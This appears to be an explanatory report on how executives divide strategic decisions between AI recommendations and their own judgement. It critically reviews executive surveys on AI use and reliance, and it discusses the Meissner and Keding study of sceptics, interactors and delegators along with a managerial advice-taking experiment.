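# How executives divide decisions between AI recommendations and their own judgement

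## What it means to share a strategic decision with AI

A strategic decision is a choice by top management that commits large resources, is hard to reverse and shapes the organisation for years. Examples include entering a foreign market, buying a competitor and dropping a product line. Executives have always taken advice on such choices from staff, consultants and bankers, and many now take it from artificial intelligence (AI) too. In Deloitte's 2026 Global Human Capital Trends survey, 60 per cent of executives regularly used AI to support their decisions. Companies mostly leave the formal right to decide with the person. The result is a hybrid decision, in which an AI system supplies analysis or a recommendation and a person makes the final choice.

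That definition covers very different arrangements. One chief executive might approve a plan whose options, forecasts and criteria all came from an AI system, while another might write the plan herself and ask the AI to find weaknesses in it. Both make the final choice, but the first has handed over far more of the decision.

### Why strategic decisions are hard to learn from

A company that makes industrial pumps might have to decide whether to fund the development of new sensors that predict when a pump is about to fail. Development would take three years and use money that other projects need. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) argues that a decision is strategic because of its ties to the company's other current decisions, to other firms' decisions and to decisions at other times, rather than because of the size of the investment. The pump maker's decision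 has all three ties. The investment pays off only if the company also hires software engineers, it loses much of its value if a rival develops the sensors first, and it affects whether the company can sell maintenance contracts later.

Executives get little practice at large strategic decisions, as Phil Rosenzweig, a professor of strategy at the Swiss business school IMD, explains in strategy+business' *Making Better Decisions over Time*. A basketball player shooting free throws sees within seconds whether the ball went in, adjusts and shoots again, but a manager may face such a decision only once in a career. The results take months or years, and by then the company has launched its next products. Success also depends on rivals and the economy, so when a foreign subsidiary prospers, the managers who set it up may be unable to tell whether they understood the market or entered it in a good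 year.

The same obstacle makes it hard to judge an adviser. The pump maker cannot ask an AI system fifty versions of the sensor question, wait for the results and count how often the advice was right. If the company follows the advice and the sensors sell, it still does not know how the rejected alternative would have turned out.

### The systems executives consult

"AI" covers tools that contribute quite different things to a decision. *Inside the C-Suite* (Capgemini Research Institute, 2026), a consultancy's survey of 500 top executives, distinguishes three kinds.

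Predictive models find patterns in past data and extrapolate them. A chief financial officer might use one to forecast how far quarterly earnings will differ from plan. Conversational assistants, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, generate text in reply to a request, and a chief executive might have one summarise investor reports and draft talking points for an earnings call. Agents can plan and carry out a series of steps, using other software, with limited human involvement. In Capgemini's example, a chief operating officer has an agent monitor factories across several regions and recommend shifts in production capacity.

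In practice, these tools differ in how much interpretation comes with their output. If a tool forecasts 9 per cent growth, someone still has to decide what that means for the sensor project. An assistant's reply may already include an interpretation, presented as a fluent argument for one course of action. An agent may have chosen which data to collect before anyone saw a reply. The categories increasingly overlap, since the makers of the main assistants now sell agent functions alongside them.

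### Where the machine enters

Capgemini Research Institute divides an executive decision into six stages and gives AI tasks in all of them except deciding and executing, where executives make the final call. The pump maker's decision might go through these stages as follows.

An AI assistant first reads market studies, patent filings and the files on earlier projects, and writes a brief. The company then generates options. One is to fund the sensors in-house, and the assistant may add others, such as licensing the technology, buying a start-up, running a pilot with a single customer or waiting a year. A predictive model then estimates cash flow under good and bad conditions, and the assistant argues against the favoured option. Kelly Jones, chief people officer at the technology company Cisco, describes asking AI why an idea of hers would not work. When the executives discuss the matter,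 the finance chief worries about cash and the sales chief about losing customers, and the assistant summarises the disagreement and proposes a trade-off. The chief executive decides. Afterwards an agent monitors the project, flags missed milestones and suggests corrections, so it helps determine when the company reconsiders the decision.

Nominally, the executive controls only the deciding stage, and earlier stages may already have narrowed the options. Suppose the brief was to find the sensor investment with the best return within three years. That cut-off excludes every option that pays off only in year six. Nobody at the meeting chose the cut-off, and perhaps nobody noticed it. The executives see the three remaining options and freely pick the one that is plainly the strongest.

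*What Makes Strategic Decisions Different* (Rosenzweig, 2013) distinguishes decisions in which people choose among options presented to them, as a shopper does, from those in which they can shape the options and influence what happens afterwards. Strategic decisions are of the second kind. An executive who accepts a ready-made shortlist keeps her formal authority but loses some of her ability to shape the options, which brings her closer to the shopper's position.

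Research on problem formulation is consistent with this. *Special Issue Introduction* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) summarises Nickerson and Argyres's argument that how people formulate a problem before any decision affects whether they treat it as strategic, and that a superficial formulation can destroy value. It also reports Lovallo and Sibony's category of "hidden" decisions, which are strategic though nobody labels them that way. The three-year cut-off looks like one of these.

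Whoever writes the brief for a decision has always had some power over the outcome, and AI can weaken that power as well as strengthen it. Capgemini cites the chair of a private Finnish company who used ChatGPT during board meetings to generate alternatives to management's proposals, widening the narrow set of options management had presented.

One approach is to leave the framing of the problem to people. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Center for Information Systems Research, divides a decision into framing the problem, acting on it and learning from the outcome. It classes decisions as strategic when they combine high risk with high ambiguity, meaning that the data allow several reasonable readings. For these, it recommends that executives own the framing and the learning while AI supports the acting. The advice draws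 on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies and has not been tested. The briefing also counts generating and evaluating options as part of acting, so a company could follow the advice exactly and still get its shortlist of options from AI.

### Ways of dividing the work

The order in which people and AI contribute to a decision matters as much as the stage at which they contribute. *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) describes three main structures: full delegation to AI, a sequence in which either the person or the AI goes first, and an aggregate of human and AI decisions.

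Under full delegation, the AI decides each case without human review. One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company that MIT CISR describes, comes close to this in customer service, where AI agents resolve more than 60 per cent of customer questions in its app. Managers set the limits beforehand, including a rule that the company must never get a customer's price wrong.

When AI goes first, it narrows the options and people choose from what remains. The pump maker might have a system screen two hundred technologies and pass five to the executive committee. This saves a great deal of work, but the committee will find it hard to spot screening mistakes because it never sees the good technologies that the system wrongly dropped.

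When people go first, AI reviews their work. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, drafts a strategy with his colleagues, then has AI benchmark it against competitors, give it a letter grade and recommend improvements. Because the executives write their draft first, anyone can see afterwards what AI changed. In practice, the two stages are rarely so separate. Benioff also consults AI on market trends while planning, so it has presumably already influenced the draft.

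In aggregation, a person and a machine each reach a judgement and the company combines them, for instance by a vote or an average. The judgements are most useful if neither side has seen the other's. General Atlantic, an American investment firm, has partly adopted this approach by adding an AI system called Ada to its five-person investing committee, though Ada has no vote. The method suits questions whose answers share a common scale, such as forecasts of sensor sales, but differing views of what business a pump maker should be in cannot be averaged.

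Shrestha and his co-authors compare human and AI decision-making on five factors: how specific the search space is, whether people can interpret the process and its outcome, how many alternatives there are, how quickly the decision must be made, and whether the process is replicable. On most of these factors, the sensor decision is poorly suited to full delegation, because the question is open-ended, the board will want reasons, and a few weeks' delay does little harm. Screening two hundred technologies is much better suited to it, which suggests dividing a strategic decision task by task.

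### Automation and augmentation

Management writers often describe the choice as one between automation, in which a machine takes over a human task, and augmentation, in which people work closely with a machine to perform it. Three influential business books had advised companies to prefer augmentation. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, argue that managers cannot keep the two separate for long, because each tends to produce the other.

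Their fullest example is the fragrance company Symrise. Its master perfumers spent two years working with an AI system that searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between ingredients and types of customer. The perfumers confirmed some links, rejected others and added their own. Once the company judged the model robust, it automated the generation of new formulas. Augmentation had led to the automation of one task, which in turn led to augmentation of the tasks before and after it. The perfumers now enter the customer's requirements, choose among the formulas the machine generates, and refine the chosen one with the machine, sometimes over hundreds of rounds.

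JPMorgan Chase did something similar in hiring. Personnel managers worked with an AI system for a year to find reliable predictors of job performance and remove biased ones. The bank then automated candidate assessment, but managers still made the final selection.

These cases illustrate the argument rather than test it, and both concern tasks that recur constantly. A company can refine a model over thousands of fragrances or applicants, but it makes too few sensor decisions to do the same, so it mostly can't move from augmenting a whole strategic decision to automating it. It can still automate parts of the decision, such as scanning patents, screening proposals and forecasting costs. As it does, the executive's own work shrinks towards setting the criteria and choosing from a list. Raisch and Krakowski also wrote that machines could perform only the specific task they were trained for.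 General-purpose assistants have since made that claim outdated, so more of the parts can be automated than they supposed.

### Reliance is not the same as trust

Reliance is the degree to which a person's final choice follows the AI's advice. It describes behaviour, unlike trust, which is what people say or feel about the system. Meissner and Keding, for example, divide executives into sceptics, interactors and delegators according to how much the advice determines their decisions.

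Overreliance means following AI advice when one's own judgement, or a check, would have given a better decision. The pump maker overrelies if it funds the sensors because of a forecast that counted the same customers twice, when a call to the head of sales would have exposed the error. Underreliance means rejecting or discounting AI advice when following it would have given a better decision. The chief executive underrelies if she funds the sensors because she likes the engineering, even though the forecast correctly shows that customers will not pay for them.

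Both terms compare the decision taken with one that was available, so a bad result does not prove that either applies. The sensors may fail because of a recession that no adviser could have foreseen. Agreement also proves little. Ada reaches the same view as General Atlantic's committee 80 to 90 per cent of the time, but that figure alone cannot show whether the members follow Ada or would have agreed anyway. Measuring reliance requires knowing what the person thought before receiving the advice.

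Executives can trust AI without deferring to it when they disagree. In Capgemini Research Institute's survey, 48 per cent of executives reported above-average trust in AI's role in decision-making, by which the institute meant confidence that it works accurately and consistently. Only 1 per cent said they tend to follow AI's recommendation when it contradicts their judgement. Another 16 per cent said they override it, 27 per cent take the matter to their team, and 56 per cent go back to the AI, either to share their reasoning or to have it run the analysis again.

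The executives described their own habits, and nobody checked their answers against actual decisions. The question also applies only to people who already hold a view. An executive who first learns of the sensor project from a brief written by an AI assistant may have no earlier judgement for it to contradict. She could truthfully report that she never gives way to AI and still rely on it heavily.

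## What surveys show about executives' reliance on AI

Most public claims about how much executives rely on AI are based on executives' own answers, which vary widely with the question. Only 1 per cent of the top executives in Capgemini Research Institute's survey said they follow AI when it contradicts their judgement. Yet Shein (2025), in *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice?*, reported that 44 per cent of executives in a survey by the software company SAP would trust AI to override a decision they had already planned. The simplest question is how many hours executives spend using AI, and the researchers who asked it were also the most careful about whom they surveyed.

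### Hours of use

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used standing panels of companies designed to reflect each country's whole economy, three run by central banks and one by Macquarie University. Asked how often they personally use AI in a typical working week, 28 per cent of executives across the four countries chose "not at all", 41 per cent up to an hour, 24 per cent one to five hours and 7 per cent more than five.

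Executives use AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, but this figure depends on how many hours each survey answer is assumed to represent. The researchers counted the four answers as 0, 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours, which gives 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.07 × 7.5, or about 1.45. The heaviest users make up 7 per cent of the sample and account for more than a third of that total. If they spend 15 hours a week with AI instead, the average rises to about two hours. The median does not depend on these assumed values and is at most an hour a week.

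These figures go out of date quickly. In the British panel, the share of executives who did not use AI fell from 45 per cent in early 2025 to 25 per cent around the end of the year, and average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours. In their paper's summary, Yotzov and colleagues first put the share of non-users at one quarter, then changed it to 28 per cent in the revised version.

This survey differs from others in how it recruits respondents. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which runs the American panel, verify who the respondents are and do not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues see the lack of payment as an advantage, because paid online surveys of sought-after groups attract impostors. They cite research by Chandler and Paolacci that put the share of impostors as high as 80 per cent. A paid online poll of a few hundred chief executives may therefore include many people who have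 never held such a job. The central banks' panels are not limited to senior managers either. In the American one, only 70 per cent of respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers.

The hours executives spend using AI are a poor guide to how they make decisions. An executive who spends an hour a week using AI to tidy her emails gives the same answer as one who spends it testing the case for an acquisition. The question also covers only personal use. If the pump maker's chief executive never opens an AI tool, but her strategy director writes every board paper with one, she is still among the 28 per cent.

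It is also unclear whether executives use AI more than their staff do. Yotzov and colleagues found that American employees use it for about 1.8 hours a week on average and British employees for about two, slightly more than executives in either country. But Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, found that frequent use rises steeply with rank in Gallup's panel of more than 30,000 American employees. By early 2026, a little over 40 per cent of senior leaders used AI frequently, compared with a little over 20 per cent of staff who manage nobody. Both results could be true if executives use AI often but briefly.

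### Use in strategic decisions

Capgemini Research Institute asked a narrower question, whether executives use AI tools to support or inform strategic decisions. It surveyed 500 respondents, including 100 chief executives, in August and September 2025. They work for organisations in 16 countries with more than $10 billion in annual revenue, whereas the Bundesbank's panel could include a German firm with a turnover of 13,000 euros.

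Seventeen per cent of the executives Capgemini surveyed use AI actively, which the institute defines as standard practice at several stages of a decision. Another 42 per cent use it selectively, in isolated decisions. A further 31 per cent are experimenting, and 9 per cent are interested but unsure how they would use it. Active and selective users together make up 59 per cent, close to the 60 per cent in Deloitte's survey. The surveys give similar figures for how many executives use AI, but differ on how much it influences them.

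Active use is highest among technology chiefs, at 26 per cent, compared with 17 per cent among chief executives and 10 per cent among other executives, such as heads of finance and operations. The sample included only 100 chief executives, so chance alone could move their figure by about seven points either way, which makes their lead over the last group uncertain.

Only 29 per cent of these executives said AI's primary role is to extend or challenge their strategic thinking. Most of the others use it mainly for research or for help with emails, meeting notes and documents. Only 7 per cent use AI in all group meetings, and 23 per cent use it in some. Richard Goff, chief procurement officer of the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, told the institute that people there use AI alone or through support teams to prepare for senior committees, but not in the live discussion. As a result, colleagues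 in the meeting see a finished argument and cannot tell which parts came from AI.

### What executives do when AI disagrees

Capgemini's 1 per cent comes from a chart with five possible answers. Three were to follow the AI, override it or take the matter to their team. The other two involved going back to the AI. Thirty-nine per cent of executives share their reasoning with it and try to understand its reasoning, while 17 per cent have it rerun the analysis or produce a new recommendation.

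Only two of the five answers show whether executives followed the AI's recommendation or their own judgement. The other three, chosen by 83 per cent of the executives, describe a procedure. Suppose an AI assistant advises against the pump maker's sensor project on the basis of a forecast. If the chief executive argues with the assistant and then accepts its advice, she is counted in the 39 per cent, even though she has followed the AI. She could also override the advice by raising the assumed price and rerunning the forecast until it favours the sensors, which would put her in the 17 per cent. On these answers, the share of executives whose final decision matches the AI's first recommendation could be between 1 and 84 per cent.

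The wording probably also pushed people away from the blunt answers. The option of reasoning with the AI included the phrase "collaborate to reach a better decision", and few executives would choose simply following a recommendation over that. The chart also covers all 500 respondents, including the 9 per cent who had not worked out a practical use for AI and so can hardly have been describing a habit.

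When asked for the three biggest risks of using AI in strategic decisions, 45 per cent of executives included over-reliance on its output, yet only 1 per cent say they defer to it. Perhaps executives see the problem mostly in other people, or perhaps they recognise that people can come to rely on AI gradually, without ever deciding to defer to it.

Executives' stated trust in AI is also lukewarm. Forty-eight per cent reported above-average trust in its role in decisions, including 31 per cent who chose the mildest positive answer, 12 per cent who reported high trust and 5 per cent who trust it fully. Chief executives, finance chiefs and operations chiefs expressed the least trust.

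### Trusting AI over one's own judgement

An August 2026 survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company, covered 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the executives, 32.8 per cent said they trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8 per cent of managers and 16.3 per cent of staff who manage nobody (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*).

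Charter counted 503 people as executives, including vice presidents, owners and founders. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four points, so the two-point gap between executives and managers could be due to chance. The main difference is between people who manage others and everyone else. The headline that executives trust AI twice as readily as ordinary workers is accurate, but it applies equally to middle managers.

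The sample leaves out everyone who does not use AI. If 28 per cent of executives are non-users, as in the central banks' survey, and none of them trusts AI over their own judgement, Charter's 32.8 per cent falls to about 24 per cent of all executives. This adjustment is rough because the two surveys define executives differently and cover different countries, but including non-users would lower the figure.

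Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, reports that 81 per cent of executives in the same survey said they always or usually check AI output before using it, compared with 71 per cent of workers. Yet executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, attributes this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. Checking may also contribute, because people who check more carefully find more to doubt and so have more doubts to set aside.

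Using AI output despite doubting it is the closest these surveys come to an admission of overreliance. But the ratio between the rates for executives and workers doesn't show how common the behaviour is. The ratio would be about the same if 10 per cent of executives and 3 per cent of workers did this, or if the figures were 66 and 20 per cent. The behaviour also isn't always a mistake. An executive with a bid closing tonight may reasonably use a forecast she doubts, provided she treats it as rough.

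Elliott offers two further explanations for the gap between leaders and ordinary staff. The first is that AI is good at summaries and high-level answers, which make up much of a leader's work, while staff deal with specifics, where its weaknesses show. The second is that many leaders feel pressure to have an immediate answer to everything. He describes a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and then quizzes her on it, though she knows the context and has spent weeks on the work. Charter's survey found that executives were more than twice as likely as workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague. Elliott's explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them.

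Wording can greatly change the answers to such surveys. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a poll of more than 1,000 employed Americans by Resume Now, a company that sells an AI résumé builder. Ninety-seven per cent said they rely first on human judgement, either their own or that of coworkers and managers. That leaves about 3 per cent who turn first to AI, compared with the 16.3 per cent of Charter's non-managers who trust AI over themselves. People in the two polls might still behave the same way, since Resume Now asked where they start, while Charter asked whose judgement they trust more and left out non-users.

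### The surveys by Confluent and SAP

Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* covers "Quick Thinking 2026", a report based on a survey of 200 British chief executives, managing directors and other top executives. The survey was commissioned by Confluent, which sells software for moving data between systems in real time. Sixty-two per cent said they use AI to make most of their decisions, and 70 per cent said they second-guess their own judgement when it conflicts with an AI recommendation. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* adds that 79 per cent trust AI to help them make complex decisions and that 46 per cent now rely on it more than on their colleagues' advice.

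The British executives in the central banks' survey offer a check on the 62 per cent. The two surveys roughly agree about non-users: 18 per cent of Confluent's leaders do not use AI for decisions at all, according to Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* (2026), and 25 per cent of the Bank of England's panel do not use it for anything. But the panel averages 1.4 hours of AI use a week, or about 17 minutes a working day. A managing director could not put most of her decisions to an AI system in that time, unless using AI to decide includes reading an AI summary of an email. Confluent's 200 leaders may be unusually keen users, but more probably they took "use AI to make" to cover everything from glancing at a summary to accepting a recommendation.

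The 70 per cent who second-guess themselves also look less alarming beside Capgemini's chart, because executives can doubt their own judgement without deferring to AI. An executive who hesitates when AI disagrees with her, rereads the figures and calls the head of sales has second-guessed herself, as a careful decision-maker should. She would also fit among the 83 per cent of executives in Capgemini's survey who neither follow nor override the AI straight away. The two surveys could be describing the same reaction, with one treating it as a loss of confidence and the other as collaboration.

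In Confluent's survey, 65 per cent of leaders said decision-making had become less collaborative since they adopted AI. If they are right, leaders may be consulting AI instead of the colleagues who would have caught its mistakes. In Capgemini's survey, 27 per cent of respondents said they take disagreements with AI to their team, which works only if the team is still involved in decisions.

Confluent's survey also contains results that suit its business. Ninety-one per cent of the leaders would feel more confident using AI if real-time data powered it, 71 per cent complained that data is out of date when it reaches them, and 67 per cent plan to invest in data streaming. Together with the findings on reliance, these results make a sales argument that leaders already rely on AI, their data is stale, and Confluent sells fresh data. This doesn't make the answers false, but it explains why the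 company asked those questions and didn't ask how often the leaders had rejected AI advice and been glad they did.

Shein reported on an early 2025 survey by SAP, which sells business software with AI built into it. In the survey, 74 per cent of executives placed more confidence in AI for advice than in colleagues or friends. Forty-four per cent would trust it to override a planned decision, and 38 per cent to make business decisions on their behalf. Eighty-five per cent of board members preferred the AI's advice, against 58 per cent of other executives. At about the same time, 45 per cent of the executives in the British panel were not using AI at all. SAP's respondents may well have been more enthusiastic, but some of them were probably also judging a technology they had barely tried.

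Comparing AI with colleagues or friends sets a low bar. A chief executive may know few people who can discuss the price of industrial sensors, and she may suspect the colleagues who can of defending their own budgets. She could prefer AI's advice to theirs and still prefer her own judgement. The 44 per cent were considering an override "based on insights", which implies that the AI had found something they had missed, whereas Capgemini's executives had to imagine an AI that merely disagreed with them.

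### Hidden use and exaggerated confidence

Self-reports are reliable only if people are candid, and many executives prefer not to discuss their use of AI. In Capgemini Research Institute's survey, 11 per cent publicly highlight AI's part in business decisions or plan to. Another 37 per cent are open about it inside the organisation but not outside, and 52 per cent do not actively communicate it to anyone. Among those who prefer not to discuss it publicly, 72 per cent fear damage to their reputation if a decision influenced by AI goes wrong, and 57 per cent worry about how clients, partners and the public would see it.

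Many executives go beyond staying quiet about their use of AI and hide it. The institute cites a 2025 SAP study in which 54 per cent of top executives admitted concealing their AI habits. Concealment may since have become less common. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) covers an August 2026 survey by WalkMe, an SAP subsidiary that sells software for helping staff use other software, though the title gives only the more reassuring half of the result. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, also told the magazine that he had asked the audience of his keynote at an SAP conference in Madrid to raise their hands if they used AI in a meaningful way, and two people did. A Gartner survey had led him to expect about 8 per cent. However, "meaningful" is a high bar, and a show of hands in front of peers lacks the anonymity of a questionnaire.

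Executives also exaggerate, so readers can't correct for concealment simply by assuming that reliance is higher than surveys report. For *C-Suite Leaders Admit Overstating Confidence in Their AI Strategy*, KUNGFU.AI and Wakefield Research (2026) surveyed 300 top executives at American companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Seventy-four per cent said they had projected more confidence in their company's AI strategy than they felt. KUNGFU.AI advises companies on AI, so it may benefit from showing that leaders are anxious and need help. The finding also concerns how executives talk about company strategy, not how they use chatbots themselves.

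A chief executive can have reason both to exaggerate her company's use of AI and to hide her own. She might tell investors that AI is transforming the company, for example, without mentioning that an AI assistant drafted her plan for it. A questionnaire that asks about "using AI in decisions" touches on both kinds of use.

### Why the figures range so widely

Much of the apparent conflict between the surveys arises because their answers describe different things. For example, an executive might use AI for 50 minutes a week, trust it more than her colleagues on market data, hesitate when it contradicts her, and then talk the matter through with it before she decides. She might also like the idea that it could one day stop her making a bad acquisition. Answering honestly, she could be among SAP's 74 per cent and its 44 per cent, Confluent's 70 per cent, and the 99 per cent in Capgemini's survey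 who do not simply follow the AI.

| Survey | Who answered | Main figures | What they can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues) | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | 28% never use AI; average 1.5 hours a week | How common and how heavy personal use is | What the AI is for, or whether it changes a choice |
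| Capgemini Research Institute, on use | 500 top executives at very large organisations, August to September 2025 | 17% active and 42% selective use in strategic decisions | How regular a part AI plays in strategy work | How much weight its advice carries |
| Capgemini Research Institute, on disagreement | The same 500 | 1% follow, 16% override, 83% look further | How executives like to describe their first response | Whose view prevails in the end |
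| Charter, as reported by Peck | 5,002 US office workers who use AI, 503 of them executives, August 2026 | 32.8% of executives trust AI over their own judgement | A gap in stated trust between managers and other staff | The views of non-users, or what anyone does with the advice |
| Confluent, as reported by ITPro | 200 UK business leaders, report dated 2026 | 62% use AI for most decisions; 70% second-guess themselves | That many leaders feel AI's pull | What counts as using AI to make a decision |
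| SAP, as reported by Shein | Executives, early 2025 | 44% would trust AI to override a planned decision | Openness to the idea of deferring | What they would do with a real decision at stake |

Measuring AI use is also difficult in surveys of companies. Yotzov and colleagues note that estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten between recent studies. A US Census Bureau survey put the share of American businesses using AI at 5 per cent in February 2024, while the consultancy McKinsey found that 88 per cent of organisations used it somewhere in their operations in 2025. Growth in adoption explains part of the difference, but the Census figure had reached only 18 per cent by December 2025. Surveys disagree even though a company's use of AI is simpler to measure than its chief executive's reliance on it.

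Commercial sponsorship can bias survey results in different directions. Confluent and SAP benefit if executives appear to depend on AI already. Capgemini sells advice on adopting AI, and its clients are reassured to see leaders collaborating with AI while keeping the final say. The 1 per cent figure therefore needs as much scepticism as the 62 per cent figure. The central banks have no product to sell, and their survey produced the least dramatic result.

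None of these surveys observed actual decisions, which limits what can be concluded even from executives' claims about their own results. Forty-seven per cent of the executives Capgemini surveyed reported that AI had noticeably improved the quality of their decisions over the past two years, though many strategic decisions take longer than that to prove right or wrong. Experimenters can record an executive's view before she sees the AI's advice, but pollsters generally do not. Asking her later what she would have done without the advice is a poor substitute, because she has already read it.

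## The study that sorted executives into sceptics, interactors and delegators

Philip Meissner and Christoph Keding, then both at ESCP Business School in Berlin, gave 140 executives the same decision to make and the same AI recommendation, so any difference in the answers had to come from the executives. Surveys cannot separate such differences from differences in the advice executives receive. *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, their 2021 article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, divided the executives into sceptics, interactors and delegators.

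### One case, one recommendation

Meissner and Keding ran a vignette experiment, in which participants read about a situation and say what they would do, with no real money or outcome at stake. Senior executives in the United States had to decide whether to invest in a new technology that would let their company pursue new business opportunities. The researchers told all of them that an AI system for evaluating such opportunities had recommended the investment. The executives then said how likely they were to invest, how much money they would commit if they did, and how much AI input they wanted in the process.

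Some executives invested up to 18 per cent more than others on identical advice, depending on their decision-making style. Journalists and the researchers' own school repeated this figure more than any other. If the most cautious group committed $10 million on average, the boldest would have committed up to $11.8 million. The article's text does not specify which styles invested the most and the least, or how many executives had each style.

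Those numbers matter because small groups differ by chance. Suppose each of the four styles in the study had 35 executives, and the amounts they named had a standard deviation of half the average. Each group's average would then have a standard error of about 8 per cent, and the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 17 per cent even if style had no effect. The real answers may have varied less, and the researchers may have used a finer analysis than comparing four averages, so this calculation doesn't refute the finding, but it is a reason not to treat 18 per cent as the established effect of an executive's style.

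Even if the gap is real, it may have little to do with AI. With or without a recommendation, a bold executive might invest $11.8 million in the technology and a cautious one $10 million, a difference of 18 per cent. Because the AI always recommended investing, following its advice looks the same as having an appetite for risk. The researchers could have separated the two by adding a group that received no recommendation, or one whose AI advised against investing. In the second group, executives who follow AI would have held back while bold ones still invested. The article's text mentions neither group.

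In *Same AI Advice Prompts Executives to Make Entirely Different Choices* (2021), MIT Sloan Management Review's press release for the article, Keding said that the same behavioural patterns remain relevant whether or not AI is involved. If he is right, part of the gap the study found reflects differences in how executives invest, rather than in how they respond to AI.

The decision was also hypothetical, as CIO Dive put it, and it had no right answer. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, uses the term "preference-sensitive" for decisions in which several options are defensible and the choice depends on how a person weighs benefits and risks. Its main example is choosing investments. Moving towards the AI's recommendation in such a decision does not necessarily mean deciding better. Meissner and Keding's executives might have been wise or foolish to invest, so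 the experiment cannot show which type of executive makes better decisions, or identify overreliance or underreliance on AI.

### From four styles to three types

A decision-making style is the way a person prefers to make choices and usually does. Meissner and Keding took four styles from earlier psychological research, examined how each related to the executives' answers, and then proposed three types of AI user. They link only two of the styles to a reaction to AI, and readers can infer from the descriptions which types those two suggest.

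| Style | Usual way of deciding | Reaction to AI given in the text | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Structured, logical assessment | Reluctant to lose autonomy | Sceptic |
| Intuitive-spontaneous | Relies on emotion, decides on the spur of the moment | None specified | Unclear |
| Dependent | Seeks help and support from others | None specified | Unclear |
| Avoidant | Postpones decisions | Happy to delegate responsibility to AI | Delegator |

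Meissner and Keding add that "others", the interactors, embrace the AI's recommendations but are also confident making strategic choices without it. By elimination, these should be the intuitive-spontaneous and dependent executives, though neither fits very well. A dependent executive could easily become a delegator because she wants someone to lean on, or she could turn AI down because she wants support from people. The intuitive-spontaneous style combines two habits that don't always go together, since a chief executive can follow her gut feeling and still take a month to decide.

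Perhaps surprisingly, the executives who resist the AI's advice are the rational ones, who assess evidence logically. Meissner and Keding's explanation is that these sceptics need to understand the details before they commit, and they see the AI as a black box. The vignette may have encouraged this reaction because, as the article describes it, the executives learned what the system had recommended but not why. A sceptic might have followed the recommendation if they could have read the sales forecast behind it.

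The text also does not give the share of executives of each type, so nobody can cite the study for how common delegators are. Capgemini's survey cannot supply those shares, because Capgemini asked executives what they do when AI contradicts them, whereas Meissner and Keding's executives had not stated a view that the AI could contradict.

### Sceptics and the illusion of control

Sceptics keep control of the process and do not follow the AI's recommendation. Their strength is that they scrutinise it. At the pump maker, a sceptic would ask where the sensor forecast came from and might discover that it counted the same customers twice.

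Meissner and Keding associate sceptics with the illusion of control, the error of overestimating how far one's own involvement improves an outcome. Suppose the chief executive sets the AI's forecast aside and spends three weeks building her own from calls to customers. By the end she knows every number in her forecast and trusts it much more than the AI's. The work may have improved the forecast, but she would probably feel surer even if it hadn't. Meissner and Keding describe the result as too much confidence in one's own judgement and too little in the AI's.

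This is a plausible account of how sceptics go wrong, but the experiment did not demonstrate it. To do so, the researchers would have had to compare the sceptics' judgement with the AI's on questions with known answers. The article also mentions no track record for the imaginary system. An executive who declines to commit millions on an unfamiliar system's recommendation may simply be prudent.

### Delegators and risk shift

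To feel less personal risk, delegators largely hand the decision over to AI, which makes them quick to decide. If the pump maker's finance and sales chiefs have argued about the sensors for two quarters, a delegator can end the deadlock by adopting the AI's recommendation.

Meissner and Keding warn that delegators are prone to risk shift, which means they feel less responsible for a choice the AI recommended and may take more risk. They compare the recommendation to a personal insurance policy. Avoidant executives usually put decisions off, which is one way to avoid blame. A recommendation from a respected system also protects them from blame, so they have less reason to wait once they have one.

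Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested a closely related idea in *Managerial advice-taking* (2023), with tiny but real payments. They asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to play the head of a business that makes walking frames and to set next year's sales forecast. An adviser, either a human marketing expert or an AI, supplied a first forecast, which the managers could adjust. The adviser's formula was deliberately poor for sales that tend to grow by 5 per cent a year. It gave 70 per cent of the weight to last year's sales and 30 per cent to last year's forecast.

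Managers whose final forecast missed by more than 10 per cent would face doubts about their competence and have to write a justification. But the researchers excused some managers from justifying their forecast, however wrong it proved, if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged. These managers therefore had to choose between a more accurate forecast, which paid slightly better, and protection from blame.

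Managers with a human adviser tended to protect themselves by keeping closer to the adviser's forecast when they could pass on the blame. They changed it by 2.76 per cent on average, compared with 5.05 per cent among those who could not. Their final forecasts were also less accurate, with an average error of 18.4 per cent rather than 17 per cent. With an AI adviser, being able to pass on the blame made no such difference. Managers changed the AI's forecast by 5.99 per cent when they could and by 5.18 per cent when they could not, and the average error was 17 per cent either way.

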